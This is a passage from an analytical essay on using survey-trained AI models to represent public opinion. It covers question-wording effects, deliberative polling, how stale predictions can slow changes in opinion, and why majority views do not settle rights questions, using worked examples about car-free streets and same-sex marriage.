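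The harm this does depends on the type of pluralism. The assistant's target changes completely with the wording under distributional pluralism, but it stays the same under Overton pluralism with a 10% minimum, because all three answers meet that minimum under both wordings.

Order effects are harder to notice because the training data leave out the order of the questions. Suh and colleagues excluded questions that depended on an earlier one, but they trained the model on each remaining question by itself. Respondents had answered these questions in a questionnaire, often after many others on the same theme. Any influence from the earlier questions is included in the response percentages, but the earlier questions are missing from the model's input.

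The question text can also differ from what respondents read. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o make small changes to questions that made little sense out of context. For example, one survey question asked respondents whether they had any of several things for spiritual purposes, including "a cross". The edited version asks, "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?" Such edits are probably harmless in most cases, but the "forbid" experiment shows that changing one word can matter.

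A survey-trained model that reproduced human wording effects might still be useful, since a developer could use it to find which questions are sensitive to wording. No well-known study has tested this. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They trained models on 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants, in which different people saw different versions of a text or question. On 40 experiments held out from training, the average Wasserstein distance between their best model's responses and the participants' fell from 0.205 to 0.151. Resampling the real participants gave 0.125. When they instead held out some of the versions within an experiment, a smaller model improved from 0.219 to 0.063.

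These scores measure how well the model predicts the answers to each version, not the difference between versions. Suppose real support is 40% under one wording and 50% under another. A model that predicts 45% for both is 5 points off each time but misses the 10-point difference. A 2026 paper makes this point in its title, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. Kolluri and colleagues report that in earlier studies, prompted models overestimated experimental effects by a factor of 2 to 10 and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10% to 32% of the time.

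General models also have their own response biases. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models on changes to survey questions that are known to affect people's answers, and most of the models did not shift the way people do. They did react to typing errors, which made no significant difference to people's answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to answer "no", whether or not that means disagreeing, while people tend to agree. An earlier answer in the same conversation can also affect later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that such order effects can come from a model's internal workings, and that they differ between models and even between releases.

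Reading answers from the probabilities of answer letters, as the SubPOP models do, seems particularly fragile in models without survey training. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared models' answers before and after reversing the answer scale. For one method that uses these probabilities, agreement was only 0.32 (1 would be perfect), even for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

Training does not necessarily stop the order of answer options from affecting a model's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) examined OpinionGPT, a model trained on Reddit posts by members of different groups. Reversing the answer scale moved its average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on surveys might work better, but Suh and colleagues' main results don't include a test with reversed options.

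The General Social Survey's paired wordings would make a good test of an opinion model. A developer could give the model both versions of all 11 questions and compare the predicted gaps with the real ones. The model should predict a gap of about 44 points for welfare and almost none for defence. A model that predicts no gap for welfare is treating the two phrases as synonyms, and one that predicts a large gap for defence is adding an effect that people don't show. The developer would have to keep these questions out of the training data, but a famous result like the welfare gap may already be in the text used to train the underlying language model, so new pairs of wordings, tried on a few hundred people each, would be more convincing.

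### What averaging can remove

The standard reply to Converse is that instability in individuals' answers matters much less for the public as a whole. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that random errors largely cancel out, leaving a stable and sensible collective opinion.

In Zaller and Feldman's data, about half of the respondents changed their answer on relations with Russia between January and June 1980. But the share who wanted to cooperate only rose from about 41% to 43%, and the share who wanted to get tougher fell from 32% to 29%. An opinion model predicts shares like these, so the instability Converse found in individual people's answers does not make the model's target unstable.

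But a stable share can still be misleading. Suppose that 30% of residents have a settled view on car-free streets, with 80% of them in favour, and that everyone else flips a coin. Support will be

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.59

Large polls will consistently find about 59% support for expansion, although the people who have thought about the issue favour it four to one. The coin-flippers' answers average out to an even split, so they pull the overall result towards 50% in every poll. They can also hide differences between groups if members of one group have thought about the issue more than members of another.

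Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. If one wording makes all the respondents think of the same objection, asking more people only measures its effect more precisely. The typical error in a survey's estimate of support, in percentage points, is roughly

√(B² + w²/m + s²/n)

Here B is a bias that all the wordings share, w is the typical size of the effect peculiar to each wording, and m is the number of wordings. The spread of individual answers is s, which is 50 points for a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly divided, and n is the number of respondents. If B is 8 points and w is 12, the results are:

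| Wordings | Respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.3 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 14.4 points |
| 9 | 10,000 | 9.0 points |

Asking a hundred times as many people barely reduces the error, while using nine wordings removes over a third of it. The error never falls below 8 points, because that part is common to all the wordings. For example, they might all mention traffic but not disabled parking. Verasight's digital twins showed that simulated samples have the same limit, and Wang and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 50 to 100 simulated people.

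A developer can easily try many wordings of a question on an opinion model, whereas a pollster has to divide the sample between them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a procedure that a developer could borrow. A language model rewrites a survey question several times, and a check then confirms that the original answer options still make sense. The rewriting model must be given those options, or it may produce a question that doesn't fit them.

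The developer could then report the range of predictions. A range of 55% to 60% would suggest that wording matters little, while a range of 19% to 62% would suggest that no single figure would be adequate. Averaging 19% and 62% gives about 40%, which describes neither what people think of welfare nor what they think of helping the poor. The range means little until someone has shown that the model responds to wording as people do.

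Survey researchers also combine several questions about the same value. If the answers to any two questions have a correlation of ρ, the reliability of the average of k questions is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences rather than chance. With a ρ of 0.4, one question has a reliability of 0.40, five have 0.77 and ten have 0.87. A developer who wants to know how much a group values personal freedom, for example, should therefore prefer a set of questions to a single one. This works only if the questions have different flaws. If ten statements all express approval of freedom, people who agree with everything will agree with all ten, so half of the statements should express the opposite view.

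An opinion model can predict a group's average score on a scale made up of several questions, because that is the average of the group's scores on each question. But if the model predicts each question separately, it can't show how members' scores on the scale are spread. Suppose half a group says yes to each of two questions. Half the members might say yes to both and the other half to neither, or everyone might say yes to exactly one. Members' scores would be split between the two extremes in the first case and identical in the second, but the model's predictions would be the same for both.

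Williams and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the links between people's answers to different questions, using 193 items from the World Values Survey and ten groups. OpinionGPT came closer than a prompted model to the real answers on individual questions, but it was slightly worse at reproducing the links, and neither model reproduced them well. Accuracy on single questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on the links, so a developer who wants to know about underlying values has to test the links separately.

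### Opinion after deliberation

None of these methods shows what people would think if they knew more. James Fishkin, a political scientist, designed the deliberative poll to find out. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give some of them balanced information and bring them together to question experts and talk in moderated groups. Afterwards, they survey the participants again.

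One such poll was the 2017 South Korean consultation on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The committee in charge published these results:

| | Resume construction | Halt construction | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| After study materials and presentations | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| After the three-day session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

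Among people who took a side, support for resuming construction hardly changed, going from 57.0% to 59.2%. But more than a third of the panel had been undecided, and nearly all of them reached a view. Mainly because of this shift, the total variation distance between the first and last rows is 0.32. An opinion model that predicted the first row perfectly would be that far from what the same people thought a few weeks later.

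People have long disagreed about which of these opinions should count. Fishkin's side argues that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think under good conditions, and that this view deserves more weight than a quick answer to a stranger. Critics reply that participants who have spent days studying an issue no longer resemble the rest of the public, whom nobody has persuaded to change their opinions. Organisers also choose the materials and the experts, which can affect the result much as a question's wording can.

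Which kind of opinion an assistant should report depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who asks what their neighbours think should hear about current opinion, including how many people are undecided. A council that asks which policy residents could accept after a proper debate needs something closer to the deliberative result. The assistant should not present one as the other. A developer who trains an assistant on what people would supposedly think after debate also has an excuse to ignore their current views.

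Deliberative polls are expensive, which makes it tempting to simulate them. Jang and colleagues tried this with the agents they had built from the Korean survey records. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a second version, each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. These are the percentages in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side:

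| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After talking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Information made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favourable in five of the six models tested. After the discussion, a majority of agents in all six models favoured halting construction, the opposite of the real result. When asked directly, the models correctly reported how the consultation had ended. Giving the plant a fictional name made little difference.

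The agents' opinions also depended little on what other agents said. In every model, agents talking alone produced results within 9 percentage points of those from the group discussion. Jang and colleagues saw the same pattern in debates on other Korean policies, where 35% to 50% of agents changed sides. In five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same on average whether or not the agents could see each other's contributions.

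Another test gave agents an argument against their position and varied its stated source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source. When it was labelled as the agent's own previous contribution, 81% to 93% changed sides. Language models acting as judges rated the debates as respectful and increasingly responsive, but groups in which nobody changed their mind scored about as well as the others.

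The simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which had moderators and experts to question, and Jang and colleagues did not test a survey-trained model. Survey training might give the agents more realistic starting opinions, but it would not teach them how people change their minds, because an ordinary poll records only what people say before any debate. For now, a developer who wants informed opinion has to bring people together to debate.

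### Measurement or forecast

In October 2026 the computer scientist Ben Recht asked, "Are polls measurements or forecasts?" The question applies to ordinary polls as much as to simulated ones. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, explains that a measurement requires something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts an outcome that has not yet happened. An election forecast can use any method that works, even one that surveys nobody, because it can be checked against the vote count. No such count exists for public opinion on most issues, and Recht thinks researchers still lack a satisfactory account of what measuring it means.

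Recht accepts that language models are good at prediction, and mentions new work in which they forecast the results of randomized trials surprisingly well. The disagreements are about measurement. Recht likes Pew's study of digital twins but asks whether the twins or the real respondents were right, and whether anyone should trust the online panel.

The panel does have the clear advantage of recording what real people said when asked. But Recht's distinction helps separate two claims a developer might make for an opinion model. The first is that it forecasts how a population would answer a given question in a given survey. The accuracy figures for SubPOP and the European model support this claim, and anyone can check a new prediction by running the survey. The second is that the model measures what the population values. More accurate forecasts can't establish this, because even a perfect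 forecast of the answers to the "welfare" question would leave open what those answers represent.

The second claim matters more for some uses than for others. An assistant that tells a user "about half of residents would probably say yes to this question" is making a forecast, and it can quote the question. A developer who rewards an assistant for agreeing with the predicted majority is treating the forecast as a measurement of values. That developer needs evidence that most people would still give the same answer if the question were reworded, if "don't know" were an option, or if they had some time to think.

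## Whether matching today's opinions would freeze them

People change their minds even about questions they have thought through, so an assistant that matches public opinion today may not match it in ten years. Critics worry that such an assistant would also keep opinion from changing. Their worry combines three claims: that an opinion model's predictions go out of date, that an assistant relying on them would hold back changes in opinion, and that a view isn't right just because many people hold it. Each claim could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

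### How quickly predictions go out of date

The General Social Survey first asked Americans in 1988 whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry. The table shows the share who agreed in several later years. From 2006 to 2018, the survey's staff mistakenly left "should" out of the question.

| Year | Agreed | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 11.8% | "should have the right" |
| 2012 | 48% | "have the right" |
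| 2014 | 56% | "have the right" |
| 2018 | 67.6% | "have the right" |
| 2021 | 64.4% | "should have the right" |
| 2022 | 67.5% | "should have the right" |

The 2012 and 2014 figures come from HeraldNet's *Most Americans support same-sex marriage*, and the rest come from Rosenfeld's *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (2023). An opinion model that had learned the 2012 result would have been 8 percentage points too low by 2014.

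Few opinions change as fast as opinion on same-sex marriage. Using only the original question wording, Rosenfeld puts the rise in support at 1.67 points a year, compared with an average change of 0.34 points a year across 504 attitudes in the same survey. At the average rate, a prediction becomes 5 points out of date in about 15 years, but at the rate for same-sex marriage it takes three. Five points is roughly the average error of the European model that Imam trained, so for most questions a prediction's age adds little to the errors an opinion model already makes. But the average understates some changes, because an opinion that rises and then falls back counts as having barely moved.

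Support for same-sex marriage has started to fall. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that it rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 but had fallen to 65% by May 2026. Florida Politics reported in 2025 that the latest General Social Survey figure was 63%. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) reports that support for laws against discrimination in jobs, housing and public accommodations fell from 80% in 2022 to 68%. A model trained on old surveys can therefore overstate support for a minority's rights as well as understate it.

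The national figure understates the recent change among Republicans. In Gallup's polls, their support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while support among Democrats stayed at 87%. A model that had learned the 2022 results would overestimate 2026 support by only 6 points nationally but by 18 points among Republicans, and it would put the gap between the parties at 32 points instead of 50.

Updating the national figure alone would fix only part of this. Imam found that carrying forward each group's last known gap from the national figure did better than the trained model on later surveys, but this method works only while the gaps hold steady. Republicans were 16 points below the national figure in 2022. Subtracting 16 points from the 2026 figure gives 49%, still 12 points too high.

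### Telling the model the date

A developer who trains on surveys from many years should give the model each survey's date. Gallup (2025) lists support for same-sex marriage at 50% in May 2012, 64% in 2017 and 71% in 2022. If the training data contain all three results with the same question and no dates, the prediction that minimizes the KL loss is their average, about 62%, which support had already passed by 2017.

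Adding the year to the prompt would let the model learn the trend, but it would still have to extrapolate beyond its last survey. Support rose by an average of 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2022. Extending that trend to 2026 gives 78%, which is 13 points too high. Assuming no change after 2022 would have been more accurate.

A model given survey dates can also treat a change of method as a change of opinion. The General Social Survey's figure fell by 3.2 points between 2018 and 2021, when its staff put the word "should" back in the question. Rosenfeld points out that the version without "should" is closer to a question about what the law is. The pandemic also forced the survey to switch from mostly face-to-face interviews to online and telephone ones. A model given the year but not these details would attribute the whole drop to a change of opinion.

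A more ambitious way to represent different periods is to train a separate model for each. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for every century from the 13th to the 21st, training versions of Llama 3 on books, newspapers, legal texts and speeches to stand in for the people of the time. The paper's own tests suggested that the models reflected historical changes in values only to a limited extent. The texts were also almost all in English, and they record the opinions of people who wrote and published, who were a tiny minority for most of that period.

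They then tested whether an assistant does better learning from current values or from a forecast of future ones. Neither approach was consistently better, and they call the results exploratory. An opinion model would need to track changes over a few years, not centuries. For now, running new polls is a safer way to keep predictions current than asking a model what people will think next year.

### A toy model of feedback

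An out-of-date prediction does more damage if people adopt it. Suppose that each year one person in ten takes up whatever opinion an assistant gives on car-free streets, and that the assistant picks its opinions at random in the proportions an old survey found. Everyone else follows the trend that opinion would have had anyway. A toy model describes what happens to support:

x_next = (1 − a)(x + d) + a·x₀

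Here x is this year's support, x_next is next year's, and x₀ is support in the old survey. The trend, d, is how many points support would rise each year without the assistant. The pull, a, is the share of people who adopt the assistant's opinion each year, which is 0.1 in this example.

If support starts at 40% and d is 1 point, next year's support is 0.9 × 41 + 0.1 × 40 = 40.9%. Each further rise is smaller, because the assistant's opinions fall further behind the public's. Support stops changing when x_next equals x, which happens at

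x = x₀ + (1 − a)d/a

With these numbers, that is 9 points above the start, so support never passes 49%, even though the trend keeps raising it every year. The table shows the points gained after 10, 20 and 40 years.

| Years | No pull | Pull of 0.01 | Pull of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.0 | 7.9 |
| 40 | 40 | 32.8 | 8.9 |

A pull of 0.01 slows the change but does not stop it within any period that matters. A pull of 0.1 greatly slows a fast-moving opinion. If assistants had existed in 1988 and kept repeating that year's opinions on same-sex marriage, support in 2022 would have been about 26% in the toy model instead of 67.5%.

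The result depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The trend might change if an assistant gives people new arguments, and some users might react against what they read. The result also assumes that the assistant keeps winning people over to the old opinions year after year. So the toy model can't show that assistants freeze opinion, but it does show that researchers need to measure the share of people an assistant persuades each year for long enough to matter.

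### What the evidence shows about feedback

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which the assistant keeps learning from its users. Suppose a resident believes that car-free streets reduce traffic. The assistant learns this belief from the resident and others and repeats it to the resident, who takes the reply as independent confirmation. The resident has in effect counted the same evidence twice and becomes more confident, and the assistant then learns from the resident's more confident opinion.

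In their mathematical model, an assistant and N − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown number from their own imperfect observations. The assistant gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the assistant's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group ends up certain of a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough, but this requires the assistant's confidence to grow with the number of users it learns from. If it gave each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, the users would have to trust it more than themselves for the same result. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. The theorem also concerns questions with a right answer, such as how closing the streets would affect traffic. Whether the city should close them is partly a matter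 of values, so there may be no right answer for opinion to depart from.

They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an authority about four subjects from a Reddit debating forum. The authority was the same model, summarising what the 100 had just said. On every subject, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one, where the scale ran from 0 to 1, the average moved from about the middle to around 0.9. Opinion therefore moved a long way before it stuck, rather than freezing where it started. It is doubtful whether people would do the same, since Jang and colleagues found that simulated people changed sides in much the same way whether or not they could see each other's arguments.

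The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that about 167,000 people had over a year on a site offering OpenAI's models. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. This diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity shifted downward after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

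They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. The study is also limited because it measured the concepts people wrote about, not their positions. Users who all discuss abortion may disagree as much as users who discuss ten different subjects.

Experiments show more directly that assistants can change opinions. Qiu and colleagues cite studies from 2021 to 2024 that found such effects when people wrote, searched or talked with a language model. In one of these studies, from 2023, writing with an opinionated model affected the writers' own views. The finding that ChatGPT's moral advice sways people even when it gives no reasons is further evidence.

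These studies suggest that the pull is above zero, at least for a while. They don't provide the yearly figure required for the toy model. An assistant that argues for one side probably pulls harder than one that describes several. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a browser extension to change chatbots' replies at random for some users. Researchers could adapt this by showing some people the current distribution of opinion and others an old one, then polling both groups a year later.

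In *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues simulated people and an assistant influencing each other by training their models of each century's people on the assistant's replies. With one training method, an assistant that learned from forecasts scored 39.0 and one that learned from current values scored 36.7, but the second scored 38.6 with another method. These differences are small, and the scoring rule is a bigger concern because it rewards closeness to the values of later centuries. If applied to the years since 2022, the same rule would count the fall in support for same-sex marriage as progress.

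### Why popularity doesn't make a view right

An opinion can be recent or popular and still be wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, bases this argument on the distinction between facts and values. We cannot learn what anyone ought to do only by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. More data or a perfectly accurate opinion model would not solve this problem.

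Gabriel also describes three ways in which preferences can mislead. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, including about other people's sexuality, and automatically counting these can restrict those people's freedom. And people who have had few opportunities may ask for little because they have come to believe they deserve little. Gabriel was discussing preferences revealed through behavior, but the problem of preferences about others seems even worse for surveys, which regularly ask what other people should be allowed to do.

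An example shows how this could affect training. Suppose that 2% of a city's residents belong to a religious minority that holds processions on the car-free streets. The other 98% slightly prefer replies that argue for a ban:

| | Reply for a ban | Reply for allowing processions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (98%) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minority (2%) | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.588 | 0.510 |

An assistant that maximizes average approval argues for banning the processions, although the majority barely cares and the minority cares a great deal. Maximizing the approval of the worst-off group would protect the processions, but it would give the same protection to a small group of residents who couldn't bear to see another religion in public. To treat the two groups differently, the developer needs a principle about whose freedom is at stake, which approval scores don't provide.

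In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from a broader criticism of using preferences as a target. They point out that if most raters don't notice some kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, an assistant trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm. A developer could instead choose raters from the people most affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. In another of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but there is a case for giving the copyright holders a veto.

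They also ask what an assistant should do when someone's preferences change. Preferences can change through learning or reflection, but also through addiction or oppression, and it is hard to say which set of preferences an assistant should then serve. The same difficulty applies to a whole population. Gallup notes that Republicans' support for same-sex marriage fell while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes. Some Republicans may have reconsidered the issue and others may have followed their party, but the percentages can't distinguish between the two.

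Neither work concludes that developers should ignore public opinion. Gabriel argues that an assistant will in practice have to follow somebody's beliefs about value, and that the task is to choose principles fairly among people who disagree, not to find the one true moral theory. A community's moral beliefs also help its members cooperate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as information about what matters, and propose that the people affected agree on standards for a good assistant. They say a good assistant respects users' autonomy and lets their values change without manipulating them.

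In the case of the car-free streets, this suggests asking the public both what the city should do and how an assistant should handle a local dispute. An opinion model could in principle predict both answers. But even if it predicted that most people want an assistant to take the majority's side, that would not make it right for the assistant to do so when a minority's rights are at stake.

### Does matching favour majorities?

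The common criticism that an opinion model would freeze the views of present majorities confuses matching the spread of opinion with always giving the most common answer. In Wu and Bodhwani's city, an assistant that matches the residents' 50–30–20 split argues for current access in 20% of its replies, while one that always gives the most common answer never does. Training with opinion shares as rewards pushes an assistant towards the second policy.

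The toy model shows how the two policies could affect opinion. Assume that there is no outside trend and that one person in ten adopts the assistant's opinion each year. These are the shares after ten years:

| | Broad expansion | Exemptions | Current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Assistant matches the frequencies | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Assistant gives the most common answer | 83% | 10% | 7% |

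Matching frequencies keeps every view at its present share, which keeps minority views from disappearing but also makes it harder for them to grow. Giving the most common answer shifts opinion rather than freezing it. A view held by barely half of the residents grows into a large majority, and would eventually be held by nearly everyone.

Matching present opinion does little to protect a group whose rights most people reject. An assistant that matched the General Social Survey in 1988 would have endorsed same-sex marriage in about 12 of 100 conversations. That is better than never endorsing it, but the assistant would usually have told a gay user who asked whether they deserved the right to marry that they did not.

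An assistant that covers several views in each reply avoids this lottery, but what it covers then depends on how much support a view needs to be included. In 1988, the case for same-sex marriage would have just met a 10% minimum and fallen short of a 15% one. A strict minimum hides new ideas while they are still unpopular. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer offers a way around this, because an answer can qualify through either evidence or popularity. For a moral question, that would mean including a rare view if people can give serious reasons for it.

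### What a developer could do about it

Regular retraining is the obvious response to both staleness and feedback. In the toy model, with a trend of 1 point a year and a pull of 0.1, replacing x₀ with a new survey result every year lets support rise by 0.9 points a year. Over 20 years it gains 18 points, compared with about 15 if the developer updates every five years and 8 if it never does. So retraining prevents the complete halt, but change is still slower. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue in *ProgressGym* that merely following people's values still tends to reinforce the status quo. New surveys will also include opinions that the assistant has already influenced, and retraining cannot separate these from the rest.

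A developer could also give predictions an expiry date. If the developer tolerates 5 points of drift, a prediction about a typical attitude could last about 15 years, and one about same-sex marriage could last about three. A prediction about Republicans' views on same-sex marriage, which have moved by an average of 4.5 points a year since 2022, would last little more than a year. But nobody knew in 2022 that those views were about to change so fast. It would be safer to poll a few hundred people on a sample of questions every year and withdraw the predictions on any subject where opinion has moved. With 400 respondents the margin of error is about 5 points, so checking each party separately would require 400 from each.

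Neither measure deals with a majority that is wrong. A developer could address that problem by setting some rights as limits that no prediction can override. Gabriel describes two philosophical versions of this idea: rights as "trumps", which defeat claims about the general good, and rights as "side-constraints", which rule out some actions however useful they are. In the procession example, the developer would decide beforehand that the assistant may not argue for restricting one religion, and would use the opinion model only for questions such as the route or the time of day.

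But someone has to write the list of rights, and it can go out of date too. If American developers had written one in 1988, they might well have left out same-sex marriage. A general principle, such as equal treatment under the law, would probably have lasted better than a list of policies, but people who accept the principle still disagree about what it requires. Gabriel adds that it may be technically hard to guarantee that a system that learns by maximizing a score will respect rights.

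Using the opinion model only to describe what people think avoids much of the problem of authority. An assistant can report that most residents want a ban on processions without supporting one. Its figures can still be old, and some users may adopt a view because it is popular, so the assistant should give the date of the survey data and could also describe how opinion has changed. For example, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and then fell to 65%. A user who reads all three figures is less likely to think public opinion is settled than one who reads only the last.

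The best argument for the opinion model is that an assistant without one can also freeze opinions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that developers' intentions and early design choices also shape a system's values. In the toy model, x₀ could equally be the view of a few hundred employees at one company. If their assistant always argued for broad expansion, it would change opinion exactly as the assistant that always gives the most common answer does, even if most residents opposed expansion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system tried to satisfy everyone's preferences at once, because its makers' incentives would not be impartial.

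This makes an up-to-date opinion model look better than a developer's unexamined judgment, at least on questions that don't involve anyone's basic rights. Outsiders can repeat a survey to find out whether opinion has moved, but they may have no way to tell whether a company has reconsidered its own views. A developer has other options, though. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points to projects that ask representative samples, or the communities a system affects most, to help write its principles. Deliberative polls could serve the same purpose. If the developer repeated this every few years and published the results, people could change the assistant's principles as well as its predictions.
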